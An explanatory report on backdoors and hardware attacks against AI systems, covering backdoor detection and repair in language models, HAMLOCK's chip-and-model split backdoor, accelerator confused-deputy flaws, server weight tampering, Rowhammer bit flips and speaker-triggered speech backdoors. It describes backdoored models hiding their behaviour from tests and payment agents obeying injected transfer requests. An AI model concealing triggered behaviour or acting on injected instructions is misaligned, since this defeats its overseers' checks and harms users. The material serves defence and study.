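*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that suggests phrases close to a backdoor's trigger but does not activate it. For a model with a trigger containing the word "deployment", the top group of suggestions included "deploy" and similar phrases. None of them set off the backdoor, so a reviewer would have a useful lead but no proof. *MetaBackdoor*, from Microsoft Research, shows that a trigger need not be in the words. It exploits positional encoding, the information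 a language model uses to track each word's position, so a scanner that looks for a leaked phrase would probably find nothing.

Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs, using a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes recognised when backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a real defender does not have. But some of the probes worked after training on pairs of generic examples without the trigger. Such a probe could stop an agent before it runs a harmful command, even if nobody had found the backdoor. The results come from models that researchers had backdoored for the purpose, and an attacker who expects a probe might train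 a model to evade it.

### Why removal remains unsolved

A large model can cost too much to throw away, so in 2024 TrojAI added rounds for repairing models. NIST scored the repairs by fidelity, which combines the drop in attack success rate with the accuracy that remains:

Fidelity = (ASR<sub>before</sub> − ASR<sub>after</sub>) ÷ ASR<sub>before</sub> × accuracy<sub>after</sub> ÷ accuracy<sub>before</sub>

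Suppose a repair lowers the tampered scam filter's attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 19%, and its clean accuracy from 95.5% to 86%. The repair has removed 80% of the attack and kept 90% of the accuracy, and multiplying the two gives a fidelity of 0.72. For language models, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

One of the programme's methods, SEAM, retrains a model on clean examples with random labels until the model loses both its intended skill and the backdoor, then restores the skill with a small number of correctly labelled examples. A method from SRI corrects the model's internal activity each time it processes a picture. In the image round, this reduced the attack success rate to 7% with little loss of accuracy, giving a fidelity above 0.9. However, the weights still contain the backdoor, so the protection lasts only while the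 correcting software stays in place.

Repairs to language models worked much less well. On the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left an average attack success rate of 66%. Even that fidelity overstates the repair's success, because clean models in the test count as if the repair had removed an attack completely. Another entry cut the attack success rate to about 41%, but its models scored only 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing among four answers.

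Backdoors are hard to remove partly because they have no separate place in the weights that a repairer could delete. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied models that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop it. Removing only the features that best detect the trigger might therefore leave the behaviour intact.

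Testers also have difficulty telling whether a repair has worked, because they can't check the model's response to a trigger they don't know. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2024 that ordinary safety training left backdoors in place. Training on deliberately provocative prompts sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the hidden behaviour appeared less often in tests but was still there.

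*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a more specialised training method, which disturbs the model's internal activity, removed hidden behaviour more effectively without knowledge of the trigger, but the method does not guarantee removal in general. Replacing a suspicious open-weight model is usually safer for an app maker than repairing it, provided the replacement is not derived from the same weights.

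## HAMLOCK, a backdoor split between a model and a chip

The TrojAI detectors examined models but not the chips that would run them. Researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida have designed a backdoor, HAMLOCK ("hardware-model logically combined attack"), that such an examination misses because half of it is in the chip. The altered model answers correctly even when the trigger is present, unless it runs on a chip with a matching hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit that makes it give the attacker's answer.

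### How a Trojan gets into a chip

Most companies that design chips no longer make them. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that a modern chip factory costs more than a single design company can afford. The designer instead sends a layout, a file with the shape and position of every transistor and wire, to an outside factory called a foundry.

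Several firms may also share the design work. The AI accelerator in a phone or car is often one block of a larger chip, and the company that assembles the chip can buy a finished design for that block from a specialist. The industry association SEMI also includes design software suppliers, makers of the masks used in production, packaging and testing firms, and distributors in the supply chain, and no single company can see all of it.

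In the NIST white paper *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) identify three stages at which someone can insert a Trojan: design, integration (when a company combines blocks from different suppliers) and manufacturing. They consider a malicious designer more dangerous than a malicious manufacturer, because the designer knows the chip well enough to pick a trigger that testers are unlikely to find, whereas the manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout. Unlike malware, a Trojan in a finished chip stays for the life of the device, because no update can remove a circuit.

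### How HAMLOCK works

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) uses the model to detect the trigger, a small square in the corner of a picture, because a circuit that could find a trigger in any picture by itself would be large and fairly conspicuous. A neural network consists of neurons, units that combine incoming numbers with their weights and pass on a single number. The attack alters the weights of at most three neurons so that they produce an unusually high number when the trigger is present. One small circuit in the chip checks for that high number. When it appears, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer.

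With a road-sign classifier, the same picture would take two different courses:

*Ordinary chip:* stop sign with the square → altered neuron gives a strong signal → later layers hardly react to it → "stop sign"

When the chip has been tampered with, a stop sign with the square on it makes the altered neuron give a strong signal. One circuit detects that signal, and a second circuit raises the score for "speed limit", so the system classifies the stop sign as a speed limit sign.

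Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives "stop sign" a score of 12 and "speed limit" a score of 3. The second circuit then adds 15 to the "speed limit" score, making it the highest at 18. The model's calculation was right, but the chip changed the result at the last step.

In the simplest version, the altered neuron is in the first layer and responds only to the corner where the square goes. A careful defender might inspect that layer, so the researchers also built a version with one altered neuron in each of three randomly chosen layers. In that version, the chip acts only if all three signals are high. The researchers had first tried attaching the circuits to a model with an ordinary backdoor, but they found no single neuron that reliably separated pictures with the trigger from those without it.

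The circuits can also combine conditions. In one test, a square in each of two corners triggered the attack every time, but either square alone had no effect. The researchers suggest that a counter could keep the backdoor inactive until a car had driven a certain distance, so that the failure would look like wear.

### Results with and without the chip

Amgain and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. They used four standard image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), German road signs (GTSRB), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and the much larger ImageNet. The table gives the attack success rates and the largest drop in clean accuracy among the versions they tried.

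| Pictures | Model | Success, one neuron | Success, three neurons | Success without the tampered chip | Largest fall in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.4 points |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 100% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 1.0 points |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 100% | 97.0% | 0.2% | 0.7 points |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 100% | 93.6% | 0.5% | 1.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 100% | 96.0% | 0.6% | 1.3 points |
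| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 100% | 93.0% | 0.1% | 2.8 points |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 100% | 97.0% | 0.1% | 2.6 points |

A customer might notice a loss of nearly three points on ImageNet, but a dishonest manufacturer could plausibly blame quantization, the rounding of a model's numbers that is usually part of fitting it to a chip. In another hardware experiment, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues found in *Evil from Within* (2023) that quantization alone lowered a road-sign model's accuracy from 97.4% to 94.5%.

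The Tennessee and Florida team designed the circuits and estimated their size with commercial software, assuming an older manufacturing process, but did not have a chip made. The one-neuron version takes up about 71 square micrometres, the area of a square about as wide as a red blood cell. This is at most 0.08% of the accelerator's area, compared with at most about 0.1% for the three-neuron version. The added power consumption was 0.05% or less on two of the three accelerators. On the third, a very compact design for VGG-16, it was 1.1% for one neuron and 3.4% for three.

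Amgain and colleagues call the circuits undetectable because differences this small disappear among the normal variations between chips. They did not test this with any method for finding hardware Trojans, so the claim is plausible but unproven. There is stronger evidence that the half of the backdoor in the model escapes detection.

### Why tests of the model find nothing

Trigger inversion, the search for a hidden trigger, finds nothing in the altered model because the square causes no wrong answers there. Neural Cleanse, a well-known trigger inversion tool, did not flag any of the HAMLOCK models, and neither did MNTD, a detector that looks for statistical signs of tampering.

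However, both tools also missed every model with DFBA, a backdoor contained entirely in the weights, which the researchers used for comparison. The tools' failure on HAMLOCK is therefore little evidence that splitting the attack helps. Two other tools, IBD-PSC and TED, provide a better comparison. They look for pictures that contain a trigger, using the model's internal activity or its reaction to changes in its weights. Their AUCs were 0.89 to 1.00 against DFBA but 0.47 to 0.51, about the same as guessing, against the model half of HAMLOCK.

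Retraining did not help much either. The one-neuron version still worked every time after several kinds of retraining, and the three-neuron version kept a success rate of about 90% or more. With one method, the researchers even retrained the model on pictures with the square, but the model already labelled them correctly, so there was no error to correct. Another defence removes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary pictures, and the researchers had to adjust the one-neuron version slightly so that it would survive.

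### Testing the model and chip together

A tester can run a picture through the model both in software on a trusted computer and on the suspect chip. If the picture contains the trigger, the two answers will differ. Warnecke and colleagues point out that many such comparisons could expose a backdoor in an accelerator but would not identify its trigger. The software has to run the quantized version of the model, because otherwise ordinary rounding could cause some of the differences.

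Again, a tester's pictures are unlikely to contain the trigger, so comparing the chip's answers with the software's may be more useful once the device is in use. Suppose a car stores some of its camera pictures along with the chip's answers. If an attacker puts the square on a stop sign, the stored picture will show it, and an investigator who reruns that picture in software will get "stop sign" where the chip gave "speed limit". A backdoor entirely in the weights would give the same wrong answer both times. So although splitting the backdoor makes it harder to find before an attack, it may be easier to prove afterwards. The investigator would still have to rule out an ordinary hardware fault.

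A brief comparison between the hardware and the original model can also miss a backdoor. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) attacked FINN, a program that turns a trained model into a design for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. FINN can compare its design with the original model, but each check runs one input and resets the design. The researchers added a circuit that counted the pictures processed and began to interfere only after a set number, which the check never reached.

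Unlike the HAMLOCK team, Ahmed and colleagues ran their Trojan on a real chip. In its most destructive form, it left the model unchanged but lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 10.1% on MNIST and from 84.2% to 10.0% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing among ten categories. A longer comparison without resets would have exposed this Trojan quickly, but an attacker could set the counter much higher.

Amgain and colleagues tried two existing detectors, STRIP and BBCal, on HAMLOCK's model and tampered chip together. Both detectors look only at the chip's answers, without a software run for comparison, and they performed close to chance. Both did little better against DFBA, so the poor results may be due to the detectors as much as to HAMLOCK's design.

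Inspectors can also examine the chip itself by grinding it down, photographing it with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the layout. This destroys the chip, so they can check only a sample. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that researchers who tried the method missed some planted changes on the smallest chips. Dorschel and colleagues later found that some standard building blocks with opposite functions look almost identical in such images. HAMLOCK should be easier to spot than a swap between two such blocks, since it adds circuitry. But the method fails if a malicious designer has already drawn the Trojan into the layout, because the chip will match it.

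In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's creators, recommends checking the finished chip and monitoring the model's internal activity while it runs. A monitor might detect the unusually strong signal at the moment of the attack. Warnecke and colleagues warn that such monitoring takes considerable extra computation, which undermines the reason for using an accelerator.

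### Who could carry it out

HAMLOCK requires an attacker to influence both the model and the chip. In the first scenario the researchers describe, this takes two separate break-ins. A customer downloads an altered model from a hub and sends it to a malicious manufacturer to build into a device, so the attacker has to make sure that the same customer gets both halves of the backdoor.

In the second scenario, the customer trains a clean model and gives it to the manufacturer, who alters the weights and adds the circuits, so the attack needs only one dishonest company. The manufacturer needs some sample pictures to prepare the three-neuron version, but customers may supply these anyway for performance tests, and the researchers used only 100. A customer could find the change by reading the weights back from the finished device and comparing them with the original, but Amgain and colleagues consider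 reading them back practically impossible on most custom hardware.

The attack best suits a device with a custom chip and a fixed model, such as a security camera or a sensor in a car. The researchers exclude general-purpose processors and graphics chips. A phone's accelerator is a harder target because it runs many models, most of which do not exist when the chip is designed. The researchers argue that a manufacturer could plant the circuits in a few parts of such a chip and have the chip's software send the altered neurons' calculations there, which would also require control of that software. If the app maker later switched to an unrelated clean model, the circuits would have no signal to detect.

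Warnecke and colleagues designed a Trojan for chips that are made before the models they will run. It stays inactive until the attacker gets access to the finished device, for instance while a car is in a workshop, and loads a few replacement weights into the chip. The chip uses these in place of the real ones but leaves the stored model unchanged, so the model still passes any checksum. They added the Trojan to a commercial accelerator design and replaced 30 weights of a road-sign model, which then classified stop signs with the trigger as right-of-way signs 78% of the time. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model beforehand but needs access to the device twice, first through the supply chain and again when it is in use.

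Such efforts make little sense for a thief who can steal passwords with a fake model on Hugging Face. Warnecke and colleagues think states and multinational companies could manage them, and sabotage of a military system or a rival's cars would be a more likely motive. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on AI accelerators have not been widely observed, and their experiments cover only image classifiers. Bhunia expects the method to work on language models too and told Help Net Security that the team is working on this.

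### A chip that wears out early

An attacker who only wants an AI product to fail can tamper with the chip alone. In *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, Heidary and Joardar (2026) propose swapping some of the wires that lead into an accelerator's adders, the circuits that add numbers. Since 2 + 3 equals 3 + 2, the swap itself doesn't change the results. But it keeps certain transistors under electrical stress for longer, so they age faster and switch more slowly. Eventually some calculations take longer than the chip allows, and it uses wrong results.

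In simulations of four years' use, image models lost 51% of their accuracy on average, and transformer models, which include most language models, lost 14%. The simulated chip had a safety margin for four years of normal ageing, so accuracy fell only after the extra wear had used up that margin. Nobody has tested the idea on a physical chip.

This attack adds no circuit and has no trigger, but the attacker cannot choose which wrong answers the chip gives or when it gives them. Comparing a new chip's answers with those from software would reveal nothing. Repeating the comparison every year would show the errors increasing, though the owner might struggle to tell sabotage from poor manufacturing.

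## AI chips that give apps access to protected memory

HAMLOCK works only if someone secretly adds a circuit to a chip. An unmodified AI accelerator can also help an attacker, because it may be able to read and write memory that ordinary apps cannot. In 2026 researchers reported that a malicious app could use this access on accelerators from six manufacturers. Another team used similar access in a data-centre system to change a running model's answers.

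### How an operating system separates apps

A phone keeps the data of all its running apps in the same memory chips. The operating system gives each app its own set of addresses so that, for example, a game can't read a password that a banking app has loaded. It divides memory into blocks called pages, often 4 kilobytes each, and keeps a page table for each app that maps the app's addresses to physical pages.

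Suppose the game reads from its page 20. The processor looks up that page in the game's table and goes to physical page 7,310. The banking app also has a page 20, but its table maps that page to physical page 1,952. Nothing in the game's table maps to physical page 1,952, so the game cannot request it. Only the operating system's kernel can change the tables.

The main processor checks an app's page table every time the app uses memory. Other hardware, such as the camera, the network chip and the AI accelerator, often uses direct memory access (DMA), reading and writing memory without sending the data through the main processor. This saves a lot of time, because the processor can do other work while the accelerator fetches, for example, an uncompressed 12-megapixel photograph of about 36 megabytes. But the accelerator does not use the app's page table, so the table does not limit which memory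 the accelerator can reach.

Many devices therefore have a second memory safeguard, the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit). BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* describes it as hardware that controls which regions of memory each device can access. For example, an IOMMU could let the camera write only to a region set aside for pictures. The IOMMU helps only if it is turned on and set to allow access to narrow regions of memory.

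### How an accelerator becomes a confused deputy

An app hands its AI jobs to the accelerator through a driver, the part of the operating system that controls a piece of hardware. The driver could copy every picture and check every command, but this would delay each job. Danduri, in a talk titled *Speed Kills*, explains that manufacturers avoid the delay with memory that the app, the kernel and the accelerator can all use. A malicious game could exploit such a design as follows:

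1. The game asks the driver for some shared memory, as any app with an AI feature would.
2. It writes a list of commands there for the accelerator. The commands include addresses that tell the accelerator where to find its input and where to put the result.
3. Instead of the address of its own picture, the game gives one that leads to the banking app's data.
4. The driver passes on the commands without checking whether the game is entitled to use that address.
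5. The accelerator looks up the address in its own page table. All apps share this one table, and the accelerator has no record of which app sent which command. It reads the banking app's data and puts the result where the game can collect it.

The accelerator read the forbidden memory on the game's behalf, which makes it a confused deputy, like a phone assistant that obeys instructions in a stranger's message. The game could also make the accelerator write to that address and so change another app's data. If the accelerator can reach the kernel's memory, the game may be able to take over the whole device.

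The operating system records which memory each app may use, but the accelerator that carries out the app's commands lacks this information. Some manufacturers make this problem worse by giving the accelerator access to entire regions of memory at once, which is faster than adding pages as each job needs them.

### Seven accelerators, six of them exploitable

Danduri and Machiry (2026) present *Speed Kills* as the first in-depth study of confused deputy attacks through AI accelerators. Their tool, DeputyHunt, uses a language model to help work out how an accelerator handles memory, from both its code and its behaviour while running. They examined seven accelerators, from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip, and found the attack feasible on six, so a vendor's presence on this list does not by itself mean that its product is vulnerable.

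Manufacturers build the same accelerator into many different chips, so the six accelerators affect over 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices, by the researchers' count. The 100 million are devices that an attacker could exploit in this way, whether or not anyone has done so. The vendors acknowledged the findings, which are listed as CVE-2025-66425 in the public catalogue of security flaws.

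The attacker must already control an app on the device, either a malicious app or a legitimate one they have taken over. According to Danduri, the attack needs little else. The attacker can then use the accelerator to get from even an unimportant app to data that the operating system was protecting.

The risk depends on the device. A phone's owner may install dozens of apps from companies they know nothing about, any of which could be malicious. A security camera usually runs only its maker's software, so an attacker would first have to find a bug in one of those programs. A bug in a minor program, such as one that adjusts the picture, would normally do limited damage, but with a vulnerable accelerator it could expose everything the camera records.

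The study did not cover accelerators from Apple, Qualcomm, Samsung or MediaTek, which are in many phones, so it does not show that a typical phone is vulnerable. Attackers have reason to look at those chips too. *Attacking NPUs of Multiple Platforms*, a 2023 talk at the Black Hat security conference by Zhang, Wu and colleagues from the Chinese company Baidu, was about the accelerators of Samsung, Apple and Qualcomm.

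### Changing a model from a server's management hardware

A running model's weights are also in memory, so an attacker with direct access to it can change the model without altering its file. Eclypsium, an American company that sells security for hardware and firmware (the software built into hardware), demonstrated this on an NVIDIA computing platform in October 2026. NVIDIA was a partner in the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026).

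The attack starts from one of two small computers that help run a server. A data processing unit (DPU) handles work such as networking and encryption so that the main processor doesn't have to. A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators manage the server remotely, even when the server is switched off. From the DPU, an attacker can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and change code and data in the server's memory, including a model's weights.

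Lyngaas (2026) covered the demonstration for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The version on Scripps News describes how the researchers altered a model's weights so that it gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. It also describes a model telling a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user would have seen no sign of it.

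The attacker generally has to be on a network that can reach the DPU or the BMC, and certain security settings must be off. An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent experts who reviewed the work for CNN, considered the attack essentially the same as other DMA attacks but saw no reason to doubt the results. NVIDIA and Eclypsium therefore largely agree on the facts, and the risk depends mainly on how often the attack's preconditions are met.

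Some evidence suggests that attackers could get into the management hardware. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits. In the talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov describes getting past the startup protections of NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and attacking the main server's memory from there. Both are the work of specialists. Eclypsium thinks states such as China, Russia or the United States could carry out a targeted attack of this kind, which is a more plausible use than ordinary theft.

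An attacker with such access would probably make a change that is harder to notice than bad medical advice. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes Eclypsium's suggestion that a small change could make a coding model more likely to choose an unsafe library or weaken the check that a website is genuine. The effect would resemble the backdoors in retrained models. Geller also reports that the easiest target is the server itself, through its operating system or graphics drivers, so some attackers would not need the DPU.

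A phone's owner cannot check for any of this. Many assistants send questions to a data centre, and altered answers come back over the same secure connection as correct ones.

### Flipping a single bit

An attacker can sometimes change memory without permission to access it. Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. If a program accesses its own row many times in quick succession, charge can leak from the row next to it until a 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse, even if the program has no permission to use that neighboring row. Researchers call this effect Rowhammer.

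Changing one bit can matter a great deal to a model because computers store weights in a form of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent, which sets the number's size. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. A weight that large can outweigh everything else in the model's calculation. Osborne (2026), in *AI’s hidden attack surface*, reports that researchers at the University of Toronto cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in the memory of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models.

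People would soon notice a model that gets almost everything wrong. OneFlip, an attack that researchers at George Mason University presented in 2025, instead flips a single bit to create a backdoor. The flip makes a smaller change to one weight, for example from 0.75 to 1.5, so the model still handles ordinary pictures well. The attacker then designs a trigger that produces a very strong signal at that weight, which pushes the attacker's chosen category ahead of the others. The attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on average, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

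An attacker using OneFlip has to run a program on the same machine as the model and know the model's weights, which is easy if the model is open-weight. The backdoor exists only in memory, so a TrojAI detector couldn't find it by examining the downloaded file, which is clean.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in a GPU's page tables instead of in a model. A GPU keeps separate page tables for each program, as a phone does for its apps, but stores them in the same memory as the programs' data. A flipped bit in a table can make one of the attacker's addresses lead to a different page. The researchers arranged for that page to contain another part of the attacker's page table. The attacker's program could then edit the table to give itself access to all the GPU's memory, including that of other programs.

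With this access, the researchers stole secret cryptographic keys and copied a language model's weights. They also altered one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to 0%. The image models' weights were unchanged, so checking them would not have revealed the tampering.

Finally, they took over the whole computer. The GPU's driver runs with the kernel's privileges and trusts certain data that the GPU is allowed to write. By corrupting this data, the researchers made the driver overwrite parts of the kernel's memory. This worked even with the IOMMU on, because the GPU wrote only where the IOMMU allowed. Two other teams also took over a computer by flipping bits in GPU memory, but their attacks work only with the IOMMU off. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes that the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS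 settings, which control how a computer starts.

Lin and colleagues tested an RTX A6000, a card for workstations and cloud servers. The attacker had to be able to run code on the card. On a shared server, any customer could be the attacker. On a video editor's own computer, the attack could come from a program the editor installed, the same starting point as in *Speed Kills*. The researchers told NVIDIA about the attack in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its existing security notice about Rowhammer.

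### Comparing the defences

No single defence deals with all these attacks. The table shows roughly what each would stop.

| Defence | Malicious app using the accelerator | Attack from a server's DPU | Flipped bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory limits for each device (IOMMU) | Can protect the kernel, but not apps that share the accelerator | Stops it if on and set correctly | Did not stop GPUBreach |
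| Checks on each app's commands | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Error correction in memory | No effect | No effect | Repairs some flips |
| Integrity checks on weights | Detects changed weights, but not stolen data | Detects changed weights, but not changed code | Detects OneFlip, but not GPUBreach's changed instruction |

Memory limits are the natural first step, since many devices already have the hardware for them. But an IOMMU normally sets limits for an accelerator as a whole, so if two apps share the accelerator, it needs access to the data of both. Danduri therefore warns that apps could still interfere with one another even if the kernel's memory were safe.

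The limits could also protect an accelerator from the computer around it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would require accelerators that can block the main computer from accessing their memory, whatever software that computer is running. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do not meet this requirement because their memory isolation depends on a protected area of the main processor.

Checking commands addresses the confused deputy problem directly, and Danduri suggests two ways to do it. The driver could inspect each list of commands before passing it on, or the accelerator could check with the main processor that an address is valid for a particular command before using it. The first option might require manufacturers to open up the closed-source code that prepares the commands, because the driver has to interpret every address in them.

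Danduri and Machiry propose checking addresses on demand, which made programs take about 15% longer in a simulation. The slowdown seems to vary widely. An automatically compiled index of their results lists 0.56% for a matrix multiplication test and 47% for MobileNetV2, a small image model of the kind that phones use. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second has 33 milliseconds to process each one. If its accelerator normally needs 25 milliseconds, a 15% delay would raise that to about 29, which is still fast enough, but a 47% delay would raise it to about 37 and the camera would start to miss pictures. A manufacturer that chose shared memory for its speed might hesitate to accept such a delay.

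To protect against flipped bits, NVIDIA recommends error correction, which stores extra bits with the data so that the hardware can find and repair small errors. Lin and colleagues ran their tests with it off. Error correction slows some GPUs by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. They found two cloud companies that rented out such GPUs with it off by default. Error correction is worth using but does not stop every attack. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* includes a warning that attacks with more flips might overwhelm it. A later attack called GPUThor got past NVIDIA's error correction, according to Security Arsenal's *GPUThor Rowhammer Attack Bypasses NVIDIA ECC Memory Protection* (2026).

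An integrity check on weights can catch changes that error correction misses. The accelerator calculates a short tag for each block of weights, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. When it reads the block again, it recalculates the tag and stops if the two differ. An attacker who changes the weights in memory cannot produce a matching tag without the key. A checksum on the model's file does not catch these changes, because the device usually checks the file before loading it.

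The drawback is extra memory traffic. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) treats all memory outside the accelerator chip as unsafe and points out that fetching security data from it adds delay and traffic. A language model on a phone reads nearly all its weights for each token it writes. If the weights take up 2 gigabytes and each 64-byte block has an 8-byte tag, the chip has to fetch another 250 megabytes per token. With one tag for every 4,096 bytes, it fetches only about 4 megabytes extra. Larger blocks suit AI accelerators, which tend to read weights in big pieces. A presentation at the NDSS Symposium, a security conference, recommends matching block size to how each chip reads memory.

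Such a check is of little use if an attacker has replaced the accelerator's firmware. Some chips can therefore prove to an outside computer which firmware they are running, a feature called attestation. According to the same presentation, 34 of the 44 accelerators it reviewed lacked this feature, and only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had complete systems for it. A survey cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that several strong protections were too demanding for microcontrollers, the simple chips in sensors and household appliances. These chips can still use secure boot, which checks a device's software when it starts but does not protect its memory afterwards.

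A manufacturer can add a command check to the driver of an existing device through an update, but an update cannot add an IOMMU or a secret key inside the accelerator. A driver update is therefore probably the most realistic remedy for the 100 million devices in *Speed Kills*, provided their makers still issue updates and accept somewhat slower AI features.

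## Two attacks on voice input

An attacker who can't access a device's memory may still be able to interfere with its voice input. In 2026 two research teams made voice systems act on words that their users had never spoken. A team at Imperial College London tampered with speech models so that they got one chosen person's words wrong. A team in China and Singapore altered the sound instead.

In many voice assistants, a speech recogniser transcribes what the user says, and a language model acts on the transcript. Newer systems use an audio language model, which takes in the sound and can answer or use tools without a transcript. The Imperial team attacked both designs, and the other team attacked audio language models.

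### A recogniser that misreports one speaker

Most audio backdoors use an added sound as the trigger, such as an ultrasonic tone or birdsong, so the attacker has to get that sound to the victim's microphone. *You Are the Trigger*, by Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), describes a backdoor that removes this step by using a person's natural voice as the trigger. The attacker needs access to the model only while training it. Afterwards, the backdoor activates when the target speaks, whatever they say. The target could be any chief executive, politician or journalist with a few minutes of speech online.

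The researchers trained the model in two phases. In the first, it learned to transcribe audiobooks and to identify which of 251 readers was speaking. Speech recognition doesn't normally require identifying the speaker, and this phase made the differences between voices much more prominent in the model's internal activity. The second phase was ordinary backdoor training, but with a voice as the trigger instead of a phrase. The researchers trained the model on recordings of the target paired with the attacker's text, mixed with recordings of other people paired with correct transcripts.

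For each target, the team used two minutes of real speech and 18 minutes of cloned speech from a voice-cloning program. With Judi Dench as the target, the cloned speech raised the attack success rate on OpenAI's Whisper-medium speech recogniser from 72.6% to 90.2%. Using four or six minutes of real speech instead of two made almost no difference. The researchers measured success only on real recordings from sessions not used in training.

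In the simplest test, the model had to replace everything the target said with a fixed phrase. The table shows how often it did so.

| Model | Judi Dench | Dev Patel | Michael Sheen | Naomi Watts | Ryan Gosling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 54.9% | 70.6% | 48.5% | 65.2% |
| Whisper-large | 99.5% | 96.0% | 91.7% | 70.7% | 88.7% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 80.8% | 38.1% | 74.1% | 54.6% |
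| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 41.8% | 8.3% | 50.9% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 8.5% | 3.8% | 43.1% | 26.8% |

Dench, the researchers' main target, was clearly the easiest, for unknown reasons. Larger versions of Whisper were more vulnerable, with the average for the other four actors rising from 26% on Whisper-small to 60% on Whisper-medium and 87% on Whisper-large. The attack was much less reliable on the Qwen audio language models. Results also varied between training runs, by about 14 percentage points for Dench on Whisper-medium, but an attacker could train several versions and publish the best one.

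With Dench as the target, Whisper-medium misfired on 1.7% of other speakers' clips, and Parakeet on none. People who sound like the target set off the attack more often. With Watts as the target, Whisper-medium misfired on 10.9% of clips from the 16 most similar voices. The Qwen models had a more obvious problem. The smaller one wrote the attacker's phrase for 26% of the clips in FLEURS, a public collection of recordings that the researchers had not used in training, and the larger one did so for 19%.

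The tampering also made the models less accurate at normal transcription. Whisper-medium's errors on FLEURS rose from 6.7 to 13.2 per 100 words, which a customer could discover by running the original model on the same recordings. Parakeet's rose only from 9.2 to 10.3, a change small enough to pass for a side effect of harmless fine-tuning.

Everyday sound conditions gave limited protection. Added noise reduced the success rate for Dench on Whisper-medium from 90% to 81%, and a moderate room echo reduced it to 84%. Limiting the sound to the frequency range of a telephone line reduced it to 53%, but results varied very widely between training runs.

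### From a false transcript to a payment

The researchers then trained Whisper-medium and the smaller Qwen model to add a request for a $5,000 transfer to whatever Dench said. Whisper added the request to 93.2% of Dench's clips, and Qwen added it to 77.4%. The researchers gave the transcripts to AI agents that had no backdoor and could make payments at a simulated bank.

Krčo and colleagues calculate their payment rates only from transcripts that contained the request. Multiplying a payment rate by the share of transcripts that did gives the chance that a single clip of Dench's speech leads to a payment. For Whisper and Claude Opus, this is 0.932 × 0.823, or about 77%.

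| Agent's model | Whisper: paid if asked | Whisper: whole chain | Qwen: paid if asked | Qwen: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 45% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 53% | 94.8% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 66% | 70.8% | 55% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 77% | 76.0% | 59% |

The rates in the paper's abstract, 96.9% for adding the request and up to 87.5% for payment, differ somewhat from these detailed results. The payment rates are also rough, because each comes from at most 32 transcripts in each of three training runs. GPT-4o's rate with Whisper varied by about 41 percentage points between runs.

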